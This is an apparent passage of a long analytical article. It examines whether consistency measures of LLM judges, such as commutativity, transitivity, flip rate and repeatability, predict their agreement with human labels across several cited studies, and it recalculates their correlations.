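Each correlation is based on only ten models, so it needs a confidence interval. The standard method, Fisher's transformation, converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the results back to r. For r = 0.88 and n = 10, z is 1.39 ± 0.74, which gives a 95% interval for r of 0.57 to 0.97.

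| Dataset and prompting | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, direct | 0.53 (−0.15 to 0.87) | 0.88 (0.57 to 0.97) | 0.16 (−0.52 to 0.72) |
| NovelEval, direct | 0.57 (−0.10 to 0.88) | 0.91 (0.66 to 0.98) | 0.39 (−0.32 to 0.82) |
| CaTeRS, direct | −0.11 (−0.69 to 0.56) | 0.40 (−0.30 to 0.82) | 0.43 (−0.27 to 0.84) |
| SummEval, chain-of-thought | 0.86 (0.52 to 0.97) | 0.93 (0.72 to 0.98) | 0.21 (−0.48 to 0.74) |
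| NovelEval, chain-of-thought | 0.86 (0.51 to 0.97) | 0.88 (0.57 to 0.97) | 0.45 (−0.25 to 0.84) |
| CaTeRS, chain-of-thought | 0.04 (−0.61 to 0.65) | −0.16 (−0.72 to 0.52) | 0.17 (−0.52 to 0.72) |

On SummEval and NovelEval, more commutative models agreed more with people under both kinds of prompt. Transitivity had a comparably strong link to human agreement only with chain-of-thought prompting. On CaTeRS, all the intervals include zero. The intervals somewhat understate the uncertainty because models from the same family are not independent data points.

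The paper illustrates its "no strong correlation" claim with Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. It says the two models have similar agreement with humans, although Gemma is more consistent. Their agreement is similar on CaTeRS, where Gemma scores 72.4% and Llama 73.1% with direct prompting, but Gemma leads by six points on SummEval.

The main table gives Phi-3-mini's SummEval commutativity as 66.9%, but a later table gives 46.9%. With the lower figure, the correlation drops from 0.88 to 0.72 and its interval widens to 0.16–0.93.

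It is hard to tell which figure is right. The later table reports how much five models improve at ranking summaries when their verdicts are averaged over both orders. If Phi-3-mini's figure is 46.9%, the less commutative a model is, the more it improves, whereas 66.9% would make Phi-3-mini an exception. But 46.9% would also imply that Phi-3-mini was right on 83% of its stable pairs, more than any of the other nine models, which seems unlikely for one of the smallest of them.

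The other oddity is that the two Llama-2 models' human agreement rates with direct prompting are 57.5% and 58.3% on both SummEval and NovelEval. Llama-2-7B's commutativity is also 57.5% on both, which looks like a copying error. Leaving both models out barely changes the commutativity correlations, which become 0.89 and 0.90. The transitivity correlations fall from 0.53 and 0.57 to 0.39 and 0.35, so the evidence for transitivity under direct prompting is weak even before considering the wide intervals.

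### Why commutativity does better

Commutativity has an arithmetic advantage as a predictor of agreement, since every unstable pair brings a judge's agreement closer to 50%. If this were the only link, more commutative models would be no more accurate on their stable pairs than other models. Checking this against the calculated accuracies gives different results for the two datasets.

On SummEval, accuracy on stable pairs, where a judge's verdict did not change, ranged from 63% to 81% and had a correlation of 0.74 with commutativity. More commutative judges therefore tended to be more accurate on these pairs, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone. On NovelEval, accuracy on stable pairs ranged only from 63% to 68%, and its correlation with commutativity was 0.42, with an interval that includes zero. Because the judges' accuracy on stable pairs differed so little, most of the variation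 in their agreement with humans came from how many stable pairs they had. The correlation of 0.91 between commutativity and human agreement on NovelEval is the highest under direct prompting, but it may be mostly arithmetic.

Transitivity has no such direct connection to human agreement, and a fixed order of presentation can inflate it, as with the always-first judge. Mistral-7B, for example, had the second-highest transitivity of the ten on SummEval (95.1%), yet it changed its verdict on 40% of pairs when the summaries swapped places. Much of its apparent ranking may have come from a preference for one position.

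In the same five-model table, that score did little to predict agreement with humans. Liu and colleagues had each model rank summaries by coherence using PairS, a sorting algorithm in which the model makes each comparison. Mistral-7B's ranking had the lowest Spearman correlation with the human one, 0.277. The researchers attribute Phi-3-mini's better result than GPT-3.5 to transitivity, but the difference, 0.339 against 0.335, is too small to support much. Averaging over both orders of each pair widened it to 0.380 against 0.363.

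Negation invariance had the weakest link with agreement on SummEval and NovelEval, probably because it also tests whether a model responds to a change in the question. A model that answers as if "less relevant" were "more relevant" will name the same passage both times, however good its original choice was. Llama-3-8B reversed its verdict on only 48.9% of SummEval prompts when asked which summary was worse, although its agreement on the ordinary question was above average. On NovelEval, Phi-3-mini reversed its verdict 39.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

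### Why chain-of-thought strengthens the link for transitivity

With direct prompting on SummEval, all ten models had transitivity scores between 82.5% and 96.2%. A range this narrow makes a correlation with any other measure hard to detect. Chain-of-thought prompting produced a wider range, from 42.6% for Llama-2-7B to 82.3% for Phi-3-medium.

Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a model apply different standards to different comparisons, but random variation could have the same effect. If a judge had a perfectly coherent ranking but departed from it at random on 2% of verdicts, about 89% of its five-item sets would have no cycle. If it departed on 15% of verdicts, 41% would have none. Llama-2-7B's drop from 88.3% to 42.6% is about as large.

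When a model's reasoning varies, its transitivity score depends heavily on how stable its verdicts are and becomes more like its commutativity score. On SummEval, the correlation between the two scores was 0.43 with direct prompting and 0.95 with chain-of-thought. On NovelEval, it rose from 0.34 to 0.79. The stronger link between transitivity and human agreement under chain-of-thought is therefore hardly independent evidence, because the two scores gave much the same ranking of the models.

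On SummEval, switching from direct to chain-of-thought prompting cut the ten models' average transitivity from 90.8% to 64.1%, but their average agreement with human annotators barely changed, from 65.6% to 65.5%. Transitivity scores from the two kinds of prompt therefore can't be compared with each other.

### Why the link disappears for event ordering

With direct prompting, the models were on average more commutative on CaTeRS than on the other two tasks. Liu and colleagues think this is because the order of events is more objective than the quality of a summary. The most consistent models were not always the most accurate. Phi-3-mini had the highest transitivity of the ten models, 97.2%, and a commutativity of 85.5%, but the lowest human agreement, 60.2%. By the same formula as before, it was right on about 62% of its stable pairs, compared with 70% to 79% for the other nine models.

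The two Phi-3 models account for most of the weakness in the correlation between commutativity and agreement. Without them, the correlation under direct prompting rises from 0.40 to 0.89. Removing data points after seeing the result is weak evidence, though, and with chain-of-thought prompting it raises the correlation only from −0.16 to 0.25. Llama-3-8B is the exception there, with the lowest commutativity of the ten models (46.1%) but the second-highest agreement (67.9%). Phi-3-medium had a commutativity of 87.4% but an agreement rate of 54.5%, not far above guessing.

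Liu and colleagues suspect that the Phi-3 models are consistent because Microsoft trained them on synthetic text, which is cleaner and contains fewer contradictions. Such training could make a model's judgments consistent without making them correct. Models may also order events using simple rules, such as assuming that a story follows the usual course of events. A model that always applies the same rule will be consistent even in stories where the rule gives the wrong order.

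## Do later comparisons of many judges find the same link?

Later studies test more judges than Liu and colleagues' ten, and much stronger ones. In the two largest, judges that give the same verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped also agree more with the labels, especially when the labels record correct answers. These studies add little about transitivity. Several small comparisons from 2026 use people's preferences as labels and find a weaker link or none.

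### Thirteen judges on SAGE

Feng and colleagues took SAGE's 650 questions from two sources. Most come from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score answers, and cover factuality, focus, precise instruction following, mathematics and safety. The rest come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

Each question has two sets of six answers. Six models of very different ability wrote one answer each for the easy set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six for the hard set, so those answers differ only subtly. Human annotators took 7.3 minutes per pair on the easy set and 10.4 minutes on the hard one. The researchers also retested one judge with the hard answers replaced by ones from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and its scores barely changed.

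The judge explains its reasoning and then names a winner or declares a tie. SAGE turns the 30 verdicts on each question into two scores, and lower is better for both:

IPI (intra-pair instability) = (pairs whose verdict changes after the swap) ÷ 15

TOV (total order violation) = smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change to form a ranking, ties allowed

IPI is one minus commutativity, so a lower IPI means a more consistent judge. On the easy set, it ranged from 0.072 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.279 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. On the hard set, it ranged from 0.250, again for Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.573 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

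To test whether these scores are related to accuracy, the researchers measured the thirteen judges' error rates on two labelled benchmarks. They report Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the judges and equal 1 when the rankings are identical.

| Labelled benchmark | Correlation of error rate with IPI | Correlation of error rate with TOV |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial subset | 0.80 | 0.79 |
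| RewardBench 2 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

These are strong between-judge correlations, but the labels tend to reflect correctness more than preference. Each item in LLMBar's adversarial subset pairs a correct answer with a wrong one designed to look appealing. People supplied the labels, but a judge that favoured polished answers, as the average reader does, would do badly. On RewardBench 2, the judge must pick the best of four answers. Feng and colleagues call its labels preference labels, but the benchmark covers factuality, mathematics and precise instruction following, where an answer can simply be wrong.

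Another problem with the RewardBench 2 result is that its error rates come from 599 questions that also make up 92% of SAGE. The answers and the task format differ, but a judge that struggles with a certain kind of mathematics question may do badly on both. LLMBar has its own questions, and its correlation is lower. But with only thirteen judges, the 95% intervals for the IPI correlation are about 0.45 to 0.94 for LLMBar and 0.67 to 0.97 for RewardBench 2, which overlap too much to show that the shared questions made a difference.

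### SAGE's ranking score mostly repeats the swap test

Feng and colleagues present TOV as a test of global logic, including transitivity. Its definition makes it mostly a second swap test, because every unstable pair forces at least one change. With 15 pairs per question, this gives:

TOV ≥ 15 × IPI

The published scores barely exceed this minimum. In the table below, the "minimum" columns are new calculations from the published IPI values, and the human row pools the 20 annotators' verdicts.

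| Judge | Easy: minimum from swaps | Easy: TOV | Hard: minimum from swaps | Hard: TOV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.08 | 1.09 | 3.75 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 2.15 | 2.16 | 6.54 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.40 | 2.49 | 6.90 | 7.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.32 | 3.41 | 8.60 | 8.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.19 | 4.43 | 6.96 | 7.69 |
| Human annotators | 2.18 | 2.24 | 4.98 | 6.52 |

Across the thirteen judges, the minimum makes up 94% to 99% of TOV on the easy set and 89% to 98% on the hard set. On the easy set, TOV and IPI rank the judges in the same order, except for one adjacent pair that is swapped. TOV's correlations with error rates are therefore not separate evidence for transitivity. They are slightly lower than IPI's on both benchmarks.

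Only the remainder of TOV can reflect cycles or similar contradictions across several pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easy set, that remainder is roughly one verdict per hundred questions. When swapping the answers doesn't change a judge's verdicts, those verdicts nearly always fit a ranking. Similarly, every cycle disappeared when Brocai and Becker counted changed verdicts as ties. The hard set is a weaker test of this because a judge that changes its verdict on half the pairs has few stable pairs that could form a cycle.

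The human annotators are an exception. On the hard set, their verdicts changed with the order on 33.2% of pairs, about the same as Qwen3-235B's 33.1%. But their verdicts needed 6.5 changes to form a ranking, compared with 5.2 for the model's.

The study's design probably explains the gap. A different person judged each order, and nobody judged two pairs from the same question in a row, so the 30 verdicts on a question came from different annotators. Combining the verdicts of people who each have a perfectly consistent ranking can still produce cycles, a known problem in voting theory. The human baseline therefore can't show that one person is less consistent than one model.

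SAGE also includes a consistency check that ranks the judges quite differently. Each judge scored the answers one at a time, and the researchers counted how often the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison. GPT-5-Chat did best on the easy set, at 77.7%, although it was only seventh by IPI. The Spearman correlation between results on this check and commutativity, calculated from the published scores, is 0.34 on the easy set and −0.34 on the hard one. Part of the reversal may come from similar answers receiving equal scores, which leaves no higher-scoring answer to match. Still, a judge that passes the swap test may do poorly on another consistency test.

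### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran a larger study in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They ran all judges at temperature 0, which keeps random variation low, and turned off or limited built-in reasoning where they could.

Each judge gave one verdict per item, which was used to measure its agreement with the labels. The test for position bias used MT-Bench and showed every pair in both orders. Seventeen of the judges also took a consistency test on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, with three to five repeated runs in each order.

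Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B is the clearest example that high test-retest reliability does not guarantee high agreement. Its reliability on MT-Bench was 0.992, the highest of the 17, but its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289, the third lowest. It also had the largest position bias of all 21 judges, 0.192, so it behaved like the judge that always picks the first answer, though less extremely.

Norman and colleagues call this combination the "consistency–bias paradox" and define it as a test-retest reliability above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Flash also qualifies, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125, though its agreement with the labels was near the middle of the judges compared. The researchers recommend checking the position bias of any judge whose test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95. That check would not catch every poor judge, since Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini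 both pass it with JudgeBench kappas of 0.283 and 0.325.

The study's tables make it possible to calculate how well each kind of consistency goes with kappa. The coefficients below are new calculations. With n judges and no ties, Spearman's formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a judge's rank on one measure and its rank on the other. Judges with equal scores share the average of their ranks. Flip rate is the share of pairs on which a judge's verdict changes after a swap. For flip rate and kappa on MT-Bench, the squared differences for the 17 judges add up to 142, so the rank correlation is 1 − 852/4,896, or 0.83. The brackets contain approximate 95% confidence intervals from Fisher's transformation.

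| Measure | Judges | Correlation with MT-Bench kappa | Correlation with JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low position bias (measured on MT-Bench) | 21 | 0.15 (−0.30 to 0.55) | 0.61 (0.24 to 0.82) |
| Low flip rate (measured on the same benchmark) | 17 | 0.83 (0.57 to 0.94) | 0.89 (0.72 to 0.96) |
| Test-retest reliability (measured on the same benchmark) | 17 | 0.02 (−0.47 to 0.50) | 0.37 (−0.13 to 0.72) |

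A low flip rate, which is the same as high commutativity, has by far the strongest link with both kinds of label. The correlations are similar to the 0.88 and 0.91 for Liu and colleagues' models on SummEval and NovelEval, although the judges here are mostly newer and much stronger.

Test-retest reliability has no visible correlation with kappa on MT-Bench (0.02) and at most a moderate one on JudgeBench (0.37). Removing one judge, Qwen 3 8B, raises the correlation to 0.62 on JudgeBench but only to 0.17 on MT-Bench.

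### Why position bias and flip rate give different answers

Judged by position bias alone, consistency appears to have little relation to agreement with people on MT-Bench. The judges' agreement scores may be too close together to show a link. Their MT-Bench kappas span 13.5 points, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench, and 13 of the 21 lie between 0.430 and 0.465. With 2,391 comparisons, sampling error alone is about 3 points in either direction, so the order of those 13 judges is partly due to chance.

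But flip rate correlates at 0.83 with nearly the same set of kappas, so their narrow range cannot be the main reason the position-bias correlation is weak. That correlation is still only 0.11 when calculated on just the 17 judges with flip rates.

The better explanation is that position bias is a net figure, so opposite tendencies on different pairs cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 has a position bias of only 0.020 but changes its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs. GPT-5.4-mini has a position bias of 0.013 but changes its verdict on 13.7%. Both have lower position bias than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.038), which changes its verdict on 3.5% of pairs and has the highest kappa of all.

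Some of the position-bias figures also seem too high. If a judge always names a winner, its net bias cannot be more than half its flip rate, because each flipped pair moves only one verdict from one position to the other. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate is 0.189, so its bias should be at most about 0.095, but Norman and colleagues report 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 also exceed the limit. The two tests used separate runs, but random variation is too small to explain a factor of two. Ties could explain it, because a judge that often declares a tie chooses the first answer less than half the time even without position bias. The researchers may also have used a slightly different formula from the one they give.

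Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench, but it predicts judges' performance better on JudgeBench, where the correlation is 0.61. On RewardBench the correlation is 0.50. Judges' scores are more spread out on both benchmarks than on MT-Bench, and JudgeBench has correctness labels.

### How much of the flip-rate link is arithmetic?

Some link between flip rate and kappa is inevitable, because changed verdicts pull agreement towards 50%. JudgeBench's stricter scoring rule doesn't add to the link here, because Norman and colleagues scored only one verdict per item.

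As with Liu and colleagues' models, the formula H − 0.5 = c(a − 0.5) gives a rough estimate of each judge's accuracy on stable pairs (a). Here H is the judge's raw match rate and c is one minus its flip rate.

On JudgeBench, judges that change their verdicts less often on hard questions also tend to be right more often when they don't change them, so the link isn't only a result of how the scores are calculated. Estimated accuracy on stable pairs ranges from 72% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and has a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with commutativity.

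On MT-Bench, the same calculation gives accuracies between 83% and 90%. Their correlation with commutativity is about −0.4, with an interval that includes zero, so arithmetic could account for the whole link with human preferences there, as it nearly could on NovelEval. However, the flip rates include pairs that people called a tie, while the match rates exclude them. If the less commutative judges changed their verdicts mostly on these close pairs, the calculation overcorrects and makes those judges look more accurate than they are.

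Consistency also depends on the benchmark. The average flip rate of the 17 judges rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, which is harder. GPT-4o-mini rose from 12.7% to 38.0% and Llama 3.3 70B from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench.

For this reason, a flip rate from one benchmark predicts kappa less well on another. Flip rates on MT-Bench correlate at 0.54 with kappas on JudgeBench, and flip rates on JudgeBench correlate at 0.60 with kappas on MT-Bench. Kappa on one benchmark doesn't predict kappa on the other well either, with a correlation of only 0.49 for the same 17 judges.

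### Three comparisons with human preferences

There is little evidence on transitivity since Liu and colleagues' paper, but one dataset allows a direct comparison. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one with more votes. The paper also tests three judges on a sample and counts how often the judges' preferences form a cycle.

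| Judge | Tests that ended in a cycle | Agreement with human preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 68.3% |

The judge with the fewest cycles agrees with people most often, but the difference in agreement is tiny. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced three times as many cycles as GPT-4o and agreed with people only 1.1 points less often. The error counts that Jahan and colleagues report imply a test set of about 1,370 pairs, so each agreement rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

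All three judges are also far from random. The researchers appear to test only sets of three in which a cycle is still possible after the first two verdicts. A coin-flipping judge would fail half of these tests, compared with a quarter if every set of three counted.

A second comparison involves two recent and very capable judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes research proposals and had both judges compare its proposals with those of three other systems. The judges decided which proposal was better on five criteria, such as novelty and clarity, and saw each pair in both orders. In the main setting, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same result in both orders on 89% of comparisons, averaged over the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 81%.

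Two researchers in the field then ranked proposals on ten topics. GPT-5.6 Sol matched their preferences exactly in 63.7% of cases (95% interval 55.7% to 70.0%) and Claude Opus 4.8 in 65.0% (55.3% to 74.3%), so the comparison could easily have missed an advantage of several points for either judge. On clarity, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in 91.2% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.8 in only 74.2%, but both judges' agreement with the human rankings was between 48% and 50%.

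Ties complicate this comparison. Ma and colleagues combined each judge's verdicts from the two orders before comparing them with people's, and recorded a tie when the judge chose a different proposal in each order. One annotator declared ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while the other annotator and both judges did so in at most 17%. The two annotators gave the same verdict only 44% of the time. If only opposite preferences count as disagreement, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people in 90.0% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8, the less consistent judge, was still slightly ahead at 92.7%.

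The newest comparison, from November 2026, has more data and shows a clearer reversal. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, each with one visitor's vote. Each judge saw the answers in both orders. If it chose the same answer both times, that answer won; otherwise the result counted as a tie. The last column below is a new estimate of how often each judge matched the voter when it named a winner. It is calculated from the published kappas and tie rates, assuming that votes split evenly between the two positions.

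| Judge | Same result in both orders | Same result in three runs | Kappa with voters | Matches voter when naming a winner (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 0.202 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% | 0.217 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100% | 0.302 | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 0.266 | 69% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% | 0.052 | 54% |

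Claude Opus 5.5 was the least affected by order but came fourth in agreement with voters. The scoring should have helped it, because the sample contains no contests that voters called a tie. Every tie from a judge therefore counts as a miss, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the fewest ties. Its lower accuracy on stable pairs outweighed that advantage. Across the five judges, the Spearman correlation between order consistency and kappa is only 0.1.

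Repeatability, which had no link with agreement on MT-Bench, has a correlation of 0.9 with kappa here. With five judges, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about once in 24 tries. Han and Kim also ran the judges under different settings. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0, which makes answers more repeatable, but the other three models did not accept a temperature setting. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have lowered both its consistency and its agreement with voters.

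## How can a judge be consistent and still disagree with people?

A consistency test compares a judge only with itself, so it misses anything that affects the judge's verdicts in the same way every time. The judge that reverses every human verdict is the extreme case. Real judges may instead repeat a weak preference because of a software setting, mark everything too generously or harshly, rank answers by criteria that people don't share, or overlook differences that people care about.

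### Low temperature makes a weak preference repeat

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each word. Suppose a judge assigns a 60% probability to answer A as the winner and 40% to answer B. At a temperature of 1, it samples with those probabilities, so two runs give the same verdict only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). At a temperature of 0, it always picks A, the more likely option. Its verdicts are now perfectly repeatable, even though its preference for A is no stronger. If people prefer B, its agreement with them on this pair drops from 40% to zero.

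*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two OpenAI judges by repeating each comparison of two answers 50 times at a temperature of 1 and 10 times at 0. At the lower temperature, the share of runs that differed from the judge's majority verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining changes to small numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers run the models. Position bias could also be a cause, because the order of the answers varied at random between runs. A judge with no randomness that always picked the first answer would change its verdict in about half the runs, and GPT-4.1-mini reached 50% on one question at a temperature of 0.

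Norman and colleagues review earlier studies that found a similar effect. Judges in those studies repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of 0 but as few as 70% at 1. Norman and colleagues ran their own tests at 0, which helps explain how Qwen 3 8B could repeat almost every verdict despite its large position bias.

Temperature affects scores too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays for the ENEM, a national school-leaving exam marked from 0 to 1,000. Each judge scored every essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the main analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The audit measures repeatability as dependability:

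φ(k) = variance between essays ÷ (variance between essays + variance between repeats ÷ k)

Here k is the number of scores averaged for each essay. Nine of the judges reached 0.80 with a single score, and the other three needed two. Eleven of the judges rescored a sample of essays at a temperature of 0. This removed 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, but moved no judge's average score by more than 9 points out of 1,000. Temperature therefore accounted for much of the judges' inconsistency but almost none of their distance from the human scores.

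### Steady leniency and severity

A judge can also give the same answer the same wrong score every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested this with 300 answers to 100 questions on facts, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very small language model by current standards. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two small LLM judges each scored it three times with a fixed rubric. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

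| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given exactly the same score three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with the average human score | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount above the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge agreed less with people. The two correlations are too close to tell apart with this many answers, but the difference in average distance is clear.

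Both judges scored answers too high. Based on the last two rows of the table, overscoring accounts for about 92% of Llama-3-8B's total error and 76% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Overscoring cannot explain the low correlations, though, because adding 23 points to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. The judges must also have ranked the answers differently from people. They agreed with people most on factual questions, with correlations of 0.592 and 0.678. On reasoning and writing, neither judge's correlation exceeded 0.16. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.506 and Llama-3-8B only 0.026.

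Noise in the human scores cannot explain the low correlations either. Pairs of annotators had an average correlation of 0.967, and the mean of all nine annotators' scores had a reliability of 0.996. Spearman's attenuation formula implies that a perfect judge could have reached a correlation close to 1.

However, the study covers only two small judges and answers from one weak model, and Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature. The judges scored answers one at a time, so the study tested repeatability but not transitivity or commutativity.

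Sunkavalli's essay judges were mostly too harsh. Their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 189 points below it for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation showed almost nothing of this 219-point spread. The spread matters a great deal for decisions with a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in the sample passed by the human score but failed by the score from Amazon's Nova Lite.

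The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who marked which essay. For a better comparison, Sunkavalli used 1,400 English essays in four sets, each scored by two trained raters. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scoring range, while the eleven judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. These figures exaggerate the contrast because they compare the extremes of eleven judges with a gap between two people. The standard deviation of the judges' averages was still 8 to 15 times that of the raters' averages.

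The table below compares each set's best judge with its human raters. Error is the root-mean-square difference in points, and the four sets use different scales.

| English essay set | Error of the best judge | Difference between two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Set 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Set 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| Set 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The best judge beat the human benchmark on only one set, even though picking the best of eleven judges after seeing the results favours the judges. The judges came closer to people in how they ranked the essays. The best judges' scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 with one human rater's scores, while the other human rater's had correlations of 0.62 to 0.77. Averaging several scores from the same judge makes the result more stable but doesn't remove the judge's severity.

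Severity does less harm in pairwise comparison. A judge that takes 189 points off every essay still prefers the same essay in each pair, so its rate of agreement with humans doesn't change. A steady offset can therefore explain why a consistent judge's scores differ from people's, but not why it prefers different essays.

Correcting the offset also left most of the error in place. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each judge's average severity on the Brazilian exam, then subtracted it from the judge's scores on other essays. The typical error fell only from 191 to 160 points. Much of the remaining error came from disagreement about individual essays.

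### A stable ranking by other criteria

People and models can reward different things in the same text. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) compared human grades with those from ChatGPT and Llama. People tended to give higher grades to longer essays with more connecting words, regardless of spelling and grammar. The models reliably detected spelling and grammar mistakes and appeared to mark essays down for them. Always marking down mistakes, like always preferring longer answers, keeps a judge's verdicts consistent even when people disagree with them.

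Different models also have different stable preferences. In Sunkavalli's data, 14.3% of the variation in scores came from particular judges rating particular essays higher or lower than their general severity would predict, while variation between repeats accounted for only 7.8%. The judges disagreed with one another consistently, so they could not all have ranked the essays as people would.

The judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* show the same pattern in pairwise comparison. At a temperature of 1, a single run matched the judge's own majority verdict 86% of the time, but the two judges' majority verdicts matched each other on 22 of 29 questions, or 76%. Majority verdicts over 50 runs contain little random noise, so most of the disagreement must reflect lasting differences between the models. With only 29 questions, the 95% interval for the 76% is about 58% to 88%, so the gap between 76% and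 86% is uncertain. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge agreed more with people.

Judges can also share criteria that people don't use. The scores of Tiwari's two judges correlated at 0.531 with each other, well above either judge's correlation with the human scores. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about evaluating legal reasoning on European Court of Human Rights cases. Its three judges followed what the paper calls a shared model pattern, and each correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average of three human annotators.

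The legal study's evidence is weaker than Tiwari's because its annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.09 to 0.14 after correcting for chance. If each annotator's scores have a reliability of about 0.1, the average of three annotators' scores has a reliability of about 0.25, and even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.5. Some of the judge's apparent disagreement with the annotators may therefore be noise in the human scores.

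*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives a more extreme example. A judge marked passages in stories written for five African communities and assigned them to categories. Its categories agreed at 0.875 on average between identical runs, but its exact-match score against the human annotations was only 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in isiXhosa, where 1 is perfect. Exact match is a demanding standard for passages of text, and the scores rose to 0.46 and 0.41 when only the type of annotation had to match. The human annotators also agreed with one another less than the judge agreed with itself.

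A judge that disagrees with people can still have criteria at least as good as theirs. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. The predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench without assessing whether an answer was correct. Either better answers tend to look different, or people are partly voting on appearance. The researchers say their data cannot show which.

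### Testing consistency and human alignment separately

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tried to measure the two properties one after the other. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Choi and colleagues used it to estimate the quality of each text from a judge's ratings. In their model, the probability that a text receives a rating of at least k is:

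P(rating ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(θ − βₖ))

Here θ is the text's estimated quality, βₖ is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of a rating of at least k, and α is how sharply the ratings respond to quality. If α is 2 and βₖ is 0.5, a text with a quality of 1 has a 73% chance of a rating of at least k.

The first phase needs no human labels. Seven judges rated texts with the original prompt and with three slightly altered versions, which contained typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. A judge passed if it met two conditions:

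- **Prompt consistency:** for each version, the researchers calculated how much estimated quality varied among texts with the same rating. The standard deviation of this figure across the four versions had to be no more than 10% of its mean.
- **Marginal reliability:** at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to reflect differences between texts and not uncertainty in the estimates.

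The second phase compares the judge's quality estimates with estimates from human ratings. One measure is the judge's gap in estimated quality between the top-rated and bottom-rated texts, divided by the same gap in the human estimates, ideally 1. The other is the distance between the two distributions of estimates, ideally 0.

When judging the coherence of summaries, GPT-4o-mini passed the first phase comfortably, with a prompt variation of 6% and a reliability of 0.92, but its ratio of 1.66 was the furthest from 1 among the seven judges. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick failed the first phase because its prompt variation was 18%, yet its ratio of 0.98 and distance of 0.24 were the closest to the human results. Screening for consistency would therefore have removed the judge that best matched people on this task by these measures.

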